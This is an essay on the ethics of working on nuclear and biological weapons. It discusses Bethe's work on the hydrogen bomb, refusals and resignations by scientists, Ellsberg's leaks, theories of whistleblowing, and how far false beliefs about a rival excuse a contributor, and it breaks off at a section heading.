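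In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hans Bethe (1950), who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, objected to a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He explained that it would destroy almost every building within ten miles, compared with one mile at Hiroshima. People told him it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty. He agreed, but thought a war fought with such bombs would destroy liberty as well. He also argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mostly about Soviet methods, so America would undermine its own cause by resorting to mass slaughter.

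The only reason Bethe accepted in the article for the United States to build the bomb was to deter the Soviets from using theirs. He and eleven other physicists had asked the government to promise never to use it first. The government did not, but he began working on the bomb within months.

In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said that his main motive had been the hope of proving that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb. Such a proof would have protected both the United States and the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1951, however, Ulam and Edward Teller worked out how to use radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fuel. Since the bomb now looked possible, Bethe felt that "we should have that first and as soon as possible". He led theoretical work on it and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953.

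Bethe was probably sincere about his first motive, because he gave the same account in an essay that he wrote in 1954 and that stayed secret until about 1980. His testimony alone would be weaker evidence, since he was defending a friend whose loyalty was in doubt and had good reason to sound willing to build weapons. Garwin and Gottfried (2005) report in *Hans in War and Peace* that he ended the essay's account by calling the bomb "a calamity", and added that once the government had decided to go ahead, "I cooperated to the best of my ability".

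*In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) quotes another explanation he gave later: "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would". He had also thought he might be "a force for disarmament" at Los Alamos. He added, "But sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist."

Bethe's first plan, to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible, had little chance of success. Showing that one design fails would not rule out others, and the advisory committee had already warned that it might take many tests to establish that no design would work. The attempt may have helped the project. Ulam's calculations, and later his work with Fermi, showed that Teller's favourite design had serious problems, and Bethe believed that the resulting despair drove Teller to the invention that worked. Someone who joins a weapons project hoping to prove it impossible should expect that finding its mistakes will help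 correct them.

Bethe's hope of being a force for disarmament turned out better. He advised Eisenhower on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and his public criticism of missile defence helped turn Congress against it before the 1972 treaty limited such systems. But he was already famous for his wartime work and his research on how stars burn, so he might have had much the same influence without working on the hydrogen bomb.

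### Refusals that other people heard about

During World War II, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, studied how to predict an aircraft's path so that guns could hit it. When a scientist at an aircraft company developing missiles later asked for a copy of one of his wartime reports, Wiener refused. The Atlantic Monthly published his letter of refusal in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that he would not publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

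Wiener knew that the company could get the report from the government, and he described his refusal as a formality. In practice, he could withhold only what he had not yet written. His refusal therefore fits Forge's argument well, since a scientist controls an idea only until he shares it. He also gave up much less than he would have by leaving a job, because he had a secure university post.

Robert Aldridge, an engineer at Lockheed, had worked on submarine-launched missiles for about sixteen years and was helping to design the section of the new Trident missile that carries the warheads. He concluded that the Navy was seeking more accuracy than it needed to retaliate against cities, and that Trident would help the United States strike first against Soviet missile silos. He resigned in 1973, although he had a large family to support, and spent the following years writing and speaking against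 the missile.

Aldridge's reason matters because he believed the weapon's purpose had changed while he was working on it. He had accepted earlier submarine missiles as a deterrent. If he had followed Forge, he would have refused those too, since nobody can guarantee that a deterrent will remain one. Trident went to sea in 1979, after he had resigned. Calling his resignation self-indulgent seems unfair because he and his family bore the consequences, although someone who thought Trident was preventing a war would say that he had also put millions of other people at risk.

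In August 1981 the Reagan administration decided to assemble neutron bombs, which kill mostly by radiation. Workers at the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, would put them together. Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, publicly urged people making the bombs to think about what they were doing, resign and look for peaceful work. The other Catholic bishops of Texas supported him, and a religious order gave money to help anyone who left.

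Very few Pantex workers quit after Bishop Matthiesen asked them to consider it, probably only a handful out of more than 2,000. Many people in Amarillo, where Pantex was one of the largest employers, were angry with him. Yet Pantex was the only plant in the country that did the final assembly of nuclear weapons, so a mass resignation could have stopped production for a time. Workers who agreed with Matthiesen couldn't know how many others would join them, and each risked losing good wages while the plant carried on as before. In 1983 the American bishops as a whole asked less of weapons workers, offering support both to those who left for reasons of conscience and to those who stayed and kept examining their work.

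### What happens when many people leave, or the keenest one does

Bethe wrote in a 1954 essay that the theoretical division at Los Alamos shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Most of them wanted to go back to teaching and open research and were not refusing the work, but their departure left the laboratory very weak, which shows what a large refusal might do. Those who remained had nevertheless tested improved atomic bombs by 1948, and many of the others became willing to return, at least part-time, when the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy.

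Bethe denied that the exodus of scientists from Los Alamos delayed the hydrogen bomb, arguing that the laboratory first needed better atomic bombs and faster computers. He was answering a book that had accused Los Alamos of stalling, so he had a motive to say this. Even so, his reasons suggest that a mass refusal may achieve little if the project already depends on technology that isn't ready.

Refusing can slow a weapons project if less scrupulous people cannot do the work as well, though people who argue against refusing often assume they can. Teller, the hydrogen bomb's greatest enthusiast, left Los Alamos in September 1951 after quarrels about staff and dates. His colleagues, many of whom had begun the work with what Bethe called heavy hearts, tested the first full-scale device on schedule on 1 November 1952. Bethe agreed with a magazine's judgement that nine out of ten of Teller's ideas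 were useless, and thought that Teller needed people with better judgement to pick out the tenth. Bethe had fallen out with Teller by then, but if he was even partly right, the reluctant scientists did work that Teller could not have done alone, and the bomb would probably have taken longer if they had all refused.

The hardest people to replace were those who would have the crucial idea. If Teller or Ulam had refused to work in 1950, the hydrogen bomb might have been delayed for years. When Teller left in 1951, after he had shared the idea, his departure did not affect the schedule. But nobody could have known in 1950 whose refusal would matter most, and Ulam found his part of the answer while studying ordinary atomic bombs.

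In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the physicist Hans Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop developing and making nuclear weapons. He was 88 and no longer did such work himself. If one scientist resigns, somebody else can do the work. Bethe's appeal was a better answer to that objection than any single resignation because he was asking everyone to refuse, though a weapons designer who agreed with him still had to decide whether to refuse before others did.

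## The case for disclosing the plan

Refusing to work on a plan achieves little unless enough other people refuse too, but a single person can disclose it. Ellsberg pointed out in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* (first published in 2010) that government wrongdoing nearly always depends on secrecy, so any one of the many people who share the secret could expose it. Yet almost nobody does. If a hundred officials know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, it has a 63 percent chance of coming out within the year. For the secret to have an even chance of lasting ten years, each official's chance of revealing it has to be about one in 1,400 a year.

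### What Ellsberg came to believe

Ellsberg concluded that people who know their government is secretly risking mass death should tell Congress and the public before it happens, even if they lose their careers or freedom as a result. Solomon (2024), in *Daniel Ellsberg’s Moral Acuity Is More Necessary Than Ever*, describes a billboard at Washington bus stops in 2014 with Ellsberg's advice, "DON'T DO WHAT I DID. DON'T WAIT". Ellsberg repeated the advice to TIME during the tension with North Korea, and said that if he could see the official casualty estimates for a war there, he would consider giving them to the press.

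Ellsberg insisted on documents because officials lie convincingly and the public tends to believe them, so they can easily deny what a witness says. He also thought the documents had to be current. In a Common Dreams article (2011), he wrote that the Vietnam papers could have prevented the escalation only if he and his colleagues had released them before it began. He therefore thought officials should go to Congress while they still had their jobs and access. Officials who resign quietly, as Rotblat did, do not reveal the secret.

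### The nuclear papers

While copying the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg also copied his papers on nuclear war planning, which the Arms Control Association says ran to at least as many pages. He thought the nuclear papers mattered more, but he decided to release the Vietnam papers first, while that war was going on. Undark quotes him as calling this a "tactical judgment". He planned to release the nuclear papers after his trial.

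He gave them to his brother Harry, who kept them in his basement in Westchester County, New York. When the FBI began hunting for Ellsberg in 1971, Harry moved them to his compost heap. He then took them to the local dump, a day before strangers came and prodded the heap. According to *An Ordinary Insanity*, a film of Ellsberg's recollections made about a year before he died, Harry buried them in a green rubbish bag inside a cardboard box, with an old stove above to mark the spot. A tropical storm then sent the stove down the hill. Harry, his wife and a friend searched for almost a year and found many green bags, but not the one he had buried.

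The papers may have been weaker evidence than the story suggests. Ellsberg told Democracy Now! in *The Doomsday Machine* that they were essentially his own notes, with some passages copied word for word, rather than whole plans. By his own standard, officials could have denied much of what was in them. He also suspected that releasing them might have put him in prison for decades, according to Reason's *Daniel Ellsberg*.

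Losing the papers does not fully explain why Ellsberg published his book on nuclear planning only in 2017, since he wrote it without them. He told Wiblin and Harris that 17 publishers had turned it down because they thought it wouldn't sell.

Ellsberg was clearer about the harm his delay had done in Vietnam. He thought that he and other officials could have averted the war by going to Congress in 1964 or 1965. In a letter that Solomon quotes, he wrote that Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, had done at 30 what he should have done at that age "instead of 10 years later". Ellsberg was 30 in 1961, when he read the Joint Chiefs' graph. He told Kingsbury (2023), in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*, that after forty years of work against the nuclear danger he had "little to show for it".

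### Silence as complicity

In his essay, Ellsberg called wrongful secret-keeping "the most widespread form of complicity in wrong-doing" and counted himself among the officials guilty of it. He thought he deserved blame for his earlier silence but not for his later leak. In the film, he said that people can take part in evil "by silence" and that the other planners' silence did not excuse his own.

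He also took back his main defence of his 1961 work, saying that if leaders had carried out his improved plan, the results would have been no less evil or destructive than those of Eisenhower's plan. This judgement relies on nuclear winter, which nobody had calculated in 1961. It shows that the improvement was worth less than he had thought, but not that he was wrong to attempt it.

*Truth and Consequence*, published in 2026, collects Daniel Ellsberg's private notebooks from 1971 onwards. In the foreword, his son Robert describes how Ellsberg studied Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, who said that a person who could know and chooses not to is directly responsible for what follows. Ellsberg applied this to his own part in the Vietnam War. It applies better to the nuclear planners who never asked how many people they would kill. Ellsberg did ask, and his failing, if it was one, was that he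 told only other insiders.

That silence helped the plan only to the extent that the plan depended on secrecy. Americans already knew that their government threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear attack, and many approved. They did not know about the deaths expected in allied countries or the automatic attack on China. Those parts would have been harder to defend in public, so silence probably protected them most.

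### Two theories of whistleblowing

The philosopher Richard De George, writing mainly about companies, based the duty to disclose on preventing harm. In his textbook *Business Ethics* he gave five conditions:

1. The organisation will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to a superior.
3. The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the organisation.
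4. The employee has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

The first three make disclosure permissible, and all five together make it a duty.

Michael Davis objected, in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), that this theory leaves out some of the best-known whistleblowers. Roger Boisjoly, a rocket engineer, told a presidential commission about the warnings his company had overruled before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. The crew was already dead, so he could not save them. Davis thought that such people speak out to avoid being part of a wrong. On his theory, a person must disclose when:

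1. What they would reveal comes from their work for an organisation.
2. They belong to it voluntarily.
3. They believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. They believe that their work will contribute to the wrong if they do not publicly reveal what they know.
5. They are justified in both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

Nothing here requires that disclosure will prevent any harm, or that the person has complained internally first.

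In 1961 Ellsberg met De George's first two conditions, if a risk of 600 million deaths counts as serious harm. He had warned Bundy in January. But he had not exhausted internal channels, because McNamara's office was using his draft to change the plan. Under De George's theory, it would not yet have been permissible for him to go public. This result is uncomfortable because the Berlin crisis could have led to war that summer, a year before the new plan took effect.

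By 1970 the internal channels had produced about as much as they were likely to. Kennedy had renewed the delegation of launch authority, and even the smallest option in the war plan was huge. Under De George's criteria, disclosure would have been permissible but probably not a duty, since Ellsberg's evidence was mostly notes and he had little reason to expect success. But De George's fifth condition, which makes disclosure a duty only when there is good reason to expect success, is too lenient when so many lives are at stake. If disclosure had cut the yearly chance of a war that would kill 600 million people from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would have saved 60,000 expected lives a year, even though nobody would have had good reason to believe it would change the policy.

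Under Davis's theory, too, Ellsberg had no firm duty to disclose the plan in 1961. He thought the existing plan was evil, but he reasonably believed that his work was making it less so. By 1970 he had lost much of that confidence, and planners were still using options that his guidance had helped to create. If keeping such a plan ready was wrong, his work was contributing to that wrong, and he owed the public an account even if it changed nothing. He left RAND that year, and on a strict reading of the second condition the duty ended with his job. That reading is too lenient, because his work was still part of the plan after he resigned.

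### Secrecy oaths

One objection is that Ellsberg had freely promised to keep these secrets, and people who handle secrets have to be able to rely on one another's promises. He answered in *On Secrecy, Oaths, and Edward Snowden* (Common Dreams, 2014) that no secrecy oath exists. Officials sign an agreement, now called Standard Form 312, as a condition of employment, but their only oath is to support and defend the Constitution. He thought the oath comes first if the two conflict.

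This argument applies well to an official who learns that a president is lying to Congress about a war. It applies less clearly to a war plan, which may be lawful however terrible it is. A first strike that Congress had not approved, though, would arguably violate its power to declare war. Ellsberg was not a federal employee in 1961. He had sworn the oath as a Marine officer, but many people who work for contractors never have.

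Ellsberg's better argument is about secrecy promises in general. People who promise secrecy do not yet know what the secret is, so the promise cannot reasonably cover everything it might be. Index on Censorship (2021) quotes his advice to young people to have their "fingers crossed" when they sign. The promise also commits those who sign to lying. When his friend Anthony Russo asked whether he knew anyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg said no, although they were in his own safe.

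### Who should decide

If a promise has exceptions, each employee has to judge when one applies. A professor told Ellsberg that nearly all of Harvard's new students in 1974 raised their hands when he asked who admired the leak, but very few did when he asked who would hire Ellsberg.

Elected leaders are supposed to control official secrets, and an analyst who publishes one overrules them irreversibly. When many people know a secret, it is surprising if they all stay silent, but it is also likely that one of them will publish it when they shouldn't. If a hundred people know something that should stay secret, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

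Disclosing a war plan leaves the decision with the leaders, who can still keep the plan and defend it. It also lets voters judge a policy they could not otherwise have known about. Going to Congress first reduces the danger of a mistake, because others can check the discloser's judgement. Ellsberg did this in 1969, when he gave the Pentagon Papers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee did not publish them, and in 1971 he went to the newspapers.

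### Policies and designs

Disclosure can also help an enemy. If Ellsberg had published the bombers' routes and timings, Soviet air defences could have used them. Kaysen discovered that a recalled bomber force would need hours on the ground, and Soviet planners could have used this to time an attack. The expected number of deaths would have been of little use to the Soviet military, but voters and allied governments could have acted on it without needing to know the routes.

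How disclosure affects deterrence depends on the secret. As Wiblin and Harris point out, giving commanders authority to launch if Washington is destroyed can discourage an attack on Washington only if the enemy knows about it, so disclosing it could have strengthened deterrence, while revealing how often communications in the Pacific failed could have weakened it. Disclosing the forecast of deaths in Western Europe might have divided NATO, but the people who would have died had a strong claim to know.

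Weapon designs are different from plans because a government can change a leaked plan but cannot make anyone forget how to build a bomb. Ellsberg accepted this. He wanted a much smaller secrecy system but would have kept the criminal penalties for disclosing nuclear weapons data, communications intelligence and the names of secret agents.

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, to show that official secrecy was stifling debate. A federal judge blocked it, distinguishing it from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. Readers did not need to know how the fuel was compressed to decide whether their country should have such bombs, so publication carried a risk for little public benefit,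 though the writer had worked from public sources.

### What disclosures have achieved

The Pentagon Papers did not work as Ellsberg had hoped. Their account ended with the Johnson administration, so they could not prove that Nixon was repeating the pattern, and Nixon won re-election in a landslide 17 months later. Ellsberg's son Robert argues that they helped end the war indirectly, because Nixon's men committed crimes against Ellsberg and the cover-up contributed to Nixon's resignation. But American combat troops had left Vietnam more than a year before Nixon resigned, so the leak can have played at most a small part in ending the war.

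The disclosure also seems to have done little harm. Ellsberg wrote that in two years of trying, the government never found a line whose release had damaged national security, and he concluded that none of the pages deserved to be secret. His conclusion goes too far, because the judge dismissed the case over government misconduct before a jury could decide.

Disclosing nuclear secrets has had mixed results. In 1977 *The Washington Post* reported that a government budget included money for a neutron warhead. Protests followed in Europe, and President Carter postponed production, which Reagan resumed in 1981. The reporter had used congressional testimony rather than a leak, but the case shows that publicity can delay a planned weapon. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, gave a British newspaper photographs that revealed a larger arsenal than most experts had expected. Israel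 kept the weapons and imprisoned him for 18 years.

In 2021 Ellsberg disclosed American plans from the 1958 Taiwan crisis for nuclear attacks on China. Disclosing them so late had no visible effect on policy, which fits his advice to release documents while they are current. But no one has tested that advice by publishing a nuclear war plan while it was in force.

### Legal protection now

An American who publicly disclosed such a plan today would have little protection. Federal law shields many employees and contractors from retaliation if they take classified concerns to an inspector general, or to certain congressional committees by approved routes. The channel for intelligence staff excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", which could rule out a complaint that a lawful war plan is monstrous.

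People who give classified plans to the press have no comparable protection. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison on each count, and a defendant cannot argue that the disclosure served the public interest. The Atomic Energy Act separately covers weapon designs, and people who reveal them intending to harm the country can be imprisoned for life. Ellsberg counted seven prosecutions for leaks under President Obama by the end of 2012, compared with three under all earlier presidents. Common Dreams reported that in 2026 Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced a bill named after Ellsberg that would limit the Espionage Act.

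## Whether the enemy was doing what the contributors believed

Secrecy kept the public from judging SIOP-62 and kept many contributors from checking the beliefs that had led them to work on it. Most defences of weapons work include a claim about a rival, such as that the enemy is building the same weapon or that stopping would leave it in worse hands. If the claim is false, the people who relied on it helped create a danger needlessly. Whether they have an excuse depends on why they believed the claim and what they did to check it.

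### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938, and refugees such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein knew how good the physicists who stayed in Germany were. The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans were as capable as his own scientists. The warning also supported his request for a faster American programme.

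The Germans knew roughly what the Americans knew, but they thought a bomb would take more effort than Germany could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* says they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project would probably fail. They never turned their research into an industrial programme and worked on a small reactor instead. Weiss's *Scientific blinders* points out that the reactor was not harmless. The physicists knew that its waste would contain plutonium, and one of them estimated that it could supply a bomb within two years.

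The Allies learned the truth gradually. British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. In January 1944 General Groves agreed that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat this as final while definite possibilities remained. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few congressmen in February that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

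Later that year the Alsos mission, a team of Allied officers and scientists, followed the armies into Europe to find out what the Germans had done. In Paris the French physicist Frédéric Joliot told them that the Germans had "made little progress", although according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many of his questioners did not entirely trust him. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. He based this on captured documents, laboratories, interviews and tests of river water. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

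Failing to find a German bomb project was evidence that there wasn't one, though Groves was right that it was not proof. Suppose he had initially put the chance that Germany had a large project at 50 percent, and that a thorough search would detect such a project nine times in ten. One search that found nothing should have lowered his estimate to 9 percent, and a second, independent search that also found nothing should have lowered it to 1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb might have justified the work. That justification ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test.

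Rotblat left when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly everyone else carried on, even after Germany surrendered. By then, the fear that had brought them to the project could no longer be their reason for staying. Szilard's opposition to bombing Japan was consistent with his original aim, which was a defence against a German bomb. The project's purpose had changed. Bush had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that their emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

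### The missile gap

Ellsberg joined RAND believing that the Soviets led in missiles, and official intelligence supported that belief. *National Intelligence Estimate*, which the State Department later published, described several possible Soviet programmes for building intercontinental missiles. The fastest would very likely have enabled the Soviets, by about mid-1961, to cripple most American bomber bases in an initial salvo. An official at the National Security Agency recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers during the 1960 election campaign.

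The agencies that made the estimates disagreed widely.

| Source | Soviet launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 50–100, after a revision | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Later American count, without the test range | 4 | 105–120, in October |

These estimates were all much too high, and the evidence for them was thin. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) still could not confirm the location of any launch site outside the test range, though it had reasonably good evidence for between two and four. In September a memorandum in the State Department records called the estimate of 50 to 100 "probably too high". On 21 September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers, based on new information, mainly photographs from the first spy satellites.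 According to Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the controversy, that month's estimates showed Kennedy that the missile gap was a myth.

Ellsberg usually gives a lower number. *A Hair Trigger away from Ending Life on Earth* (Wilson, 2018) reports a talk in which Ellsberg said that the Soviets had claimed thousands of missiles, the CIA had estimated about 150, and the real number was four. Four was not the official figure in September 1961, but it matches a 1963 estimate, also in the State Department records, that the Soviets had put their first type of intercontinental missile on only four launchers at a single site.

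In his 2017 book, Ellsberg recalled that General Power, who commanded the bombers, had believed in August 1961 that the Soviets had 1,000 missiles. He also recalled telling senior RAND colleagues about the new number, which he said did little to change what they worked on. The United States also kept buying weapons, and its next war plan was no smaller than SIOP-62. Some of this was defensible, because the September estimate confirmed that the Soviets had many medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe, and their long-range force grew over the next two years. Protecting bombers from surprise attack was still useful, but much less urgent than RAND had thought.

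The discovery that the Soviet Union had few missile sites removed a reason to fear a Soviet attack, but it also made an American one look more practical. Kaysen could plan his small first strike only because he counted so few sites, and his raid would have been hopeless if the Air Force had been right about 200 launchers.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons in April 1972. But Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). They gave part of the work to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

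Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme for a history of it. All the interviewees had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was cheating by still developing these weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

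Senior Soviet intelligence officials were better placed to know the truth. Leitenberg found that their agencies never located an American programme after 1971, and Zilinskas thinks the most senior officials must have known it had ended. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director in 1988, reached the same conclusion in his memoir, where he wrote, "We were the victims of our own gullibility" (quoted in The New York Review of Books).

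The United States may have strengthened the false belief. The FBI and the Army had been feeding the Soviets misleading information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret programme continued. Officials ended the deception in mid-1971. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" and suggested that it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger suggestion from the same book, that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of one part of the Soviet programme. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the Soviet decision. The Central Committee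 papers he had seen do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

Ambition is another possible explanation. Zilinskas assigns much of the responsibility to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. Because military projects attracted money, Ovchinnikov probably argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make weapons. In one possibly apocryphal account, he said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs but everyone would support one weapon. Several scientists told the historians that he cared about power and funding rather than the weapons.

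Alibek got the chance to check in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites. His superior told him to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever he saw. In an interview for Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said another general had threatened to dismiss subordinates who found none. Alibek saw abandoned buildings, reported that there was no programme, and resigned his commission within two weeks.

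His resignation suggests that the belief mattered to him, but the Soviet Union dissolved that same month, and British and American inspectors had already found clear evidence of its programme. He also had reasons to present himself as someone who had been deceived. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* examines how he later profited from warning Americans about biological weapons. Inspectors told the reviewer for The New York Review of Books that his memoir contained many inaccuracies but did not exaggerate the programme's scale.

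Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. In his first interview (Urban 1993, *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*), he said that nobody had told him directly why the institute existed, but he had discovered the programme's aims from top-secret documents. He also said he had not known that the work broke a treaty until after he defected. That claim is hard to believe, since the treaty was public and Soviet officials were telling scientists that it was a cover for American cheating. By his account, he left out of disgust, but many of his colleagues saw no reason to give up "a high-paid job".

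The programme also made little sense as a response to American cheating. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, as Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons to retaliate with. So even a scientist who believed the briefings had reason to question the purpose of his work.

### Fears that were justified

Contributors were often right about their rivals. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came within the few years that the Franck Report had predicted. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb by 1948, well before Truman announced the American effort, and tested a full-scale design in 1955. Bethe, who wanted the United States to have the bomb first, was therefore right that the Soviets were pursuing it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. This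 is a reason to doubt that the mutual pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed would have worked, though nobody tried it.

The Soviets also had good reason for their earlier fear of biological weapons. In 1945 the Red Army reached a Japanese weapons unit in Manchuria and found a large programme, and Soviet investigators learned that the Japanese had contaminated water near the border. The United States had an offensive programme before 1969, which the biologist Matthew Meselson calls "very extensive" in PBS's *Dr. Matthew Meselson*. Western governments were also right to suspect the Soviets. An inspector told PBS that Pasechnik's information had prepared the team for the worst.

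Several of the false beliefs had therefore once been true or nearly true. In early 1942 German and American physicists had been in similar positions, and the United States had been developing biological weapons until Nixon ended the program. These contributors or their leaders went wrong mainly because they didn't notice that the rival had changed.

Correctly believing that a rival is building a weapon does not by itself justify building the same one. After Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviets built far more of them, as a critic might have feared. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and no attack came. Before Nixon's decision, Meselson had argued that an American programme would develop methods that other countries could copy. Leitenberg found that nearly every direction of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the earlier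 American work, which supports Meselson's argument.

### When a false belief is an excuse

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts and sends the ship to sea with a clear conscience. It sinks, everyone aboard dies, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had, and thought he would have been just as wrong if it had arrived safely.

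The philosopher Holly Smith, in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), distinguished a failure to learn something from the harmful act that follows. A doctor who never reads the journals may later injure a patient with a treatment that other doctors know is dangerous. He is clearly to blame for not reading, but it is less clear whether he is to blame for the injury, since he meant to help. An engineer who never asks what the enemy is doing is in a similar position, and he is at fault for not asking even if the enemy turns out to be racing.

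A false belief excuses a contributor only if the work would have been justified had the belief been true, he had good evidence for it, and he checked it as carefully as the stakes demanded. The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project in 1942 meet these conditions. RAND analysts who worked to protect bombers in 1960 mostly meet them too, but even a real missile gap would not have justified putting China on the target list. Soviet biologists fail the first condition if a secret arsenal could not have protected their country.

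The duty to inquire depends on what an answer might prevent. Let p be the contributor's confidence that the rival really has the weapon, d the chance that asking would reveal a mistake if there is one, and H the number of deaths to expect from his work if he is mistaken. The number that inquiry should save is

(1 − p) × d × H

If a contributor is 95 percent confident in his belief about the enemy, has an even chance of learning the truth by asking, and would otherwise cause 1,000 expected deaths, asking saves 25 lives in expectation. Even a confident person should ask in that case. But if secrecy cuts his chance of learning the truth to 1 percent, asking saves only half a life in expectation, and he may reasonably decide that it is not worth a prison sentence. Secrecy therefore excuses junior staff much more than it excuses Groves or the heads of the KGB, who could see the intelligence and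 decided who else saw it. The calculation assumes that a contributor who learned the truth would stop, which most of the Manhattan Project's scientists did not.

One test of a claim is whether the person making it would have made it even if it were false. If the KGB would have accused America of cheating whether or not it was, the briefings gave the scientists no evidence that it was. A Soviet inspector who would lose his job unless he found a weapons programme could not have proved much by reporting one. Alibek's report that there was none is more convincing because he had been told to say the opposite.

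Career interest is a reason for the same suspicion. The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to receive most of the money for American ones. The Army and Navy competed with it for that money, which gave them a motive to guess low. Yet their figure for mid-1961 was about twelve times too high, so opposing biases do not guarantee that the truth lies between the estimates. An analyst whose employer would lose its main purpose if the threat disappeared should therefore seek evidence from someone with no stake in the answer.

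Fear can excuse people who stay silent. Alibek described an engineer called Markin who left the programme to live quietly in the countryside. The KGB watched him, and he later went swimming and never returned. A Soviet scientist who knew of such a case had a much better reason not to ask questions than an American at Los Alamos, even though security officers there threatened Rotblat with arrest.

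Danger is a weaker excuse for not thinking about one's own work. On the night of the Hiroshima bombing, British agents secretly recorded the German physicists they were holding in a country house. One of them, Walther Gerlach, asked, "What were we working for?" Otto Hahn answered by listing technical aims, such as building an engine and weighing atoms. Weiss infers from the recordings that the physicists had hardly discussed the ethics of their work in five years. They might have been more careful under Nazi rule than the recordings show, but each man could still have asked himself the question.

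Alibek was mistaken about America, but he wrote that he had known his research could be used to kill people and could not reconcile this with the pleasure the work gave him.

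## How working inside changes a person's judgement

Alibek continued to feel uneasy about his work even while he enjoyed it, but another scientist might have lost that unease. Someone who stays to make a plan less deadly has to be able to see, years later, that it is still too deadly. People who advise leaving often assume that insiders lose this ability.

Insiders seem to approve of weapons work more than outsiders do, but that alone doesn't show that the work distorted their judgement. It may instead have taught them something outsiders don't know, or people who disapproved may never have applied. Some insiders may also disapprove but keep quiet, as John Rubel did.

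### Rubel's silence

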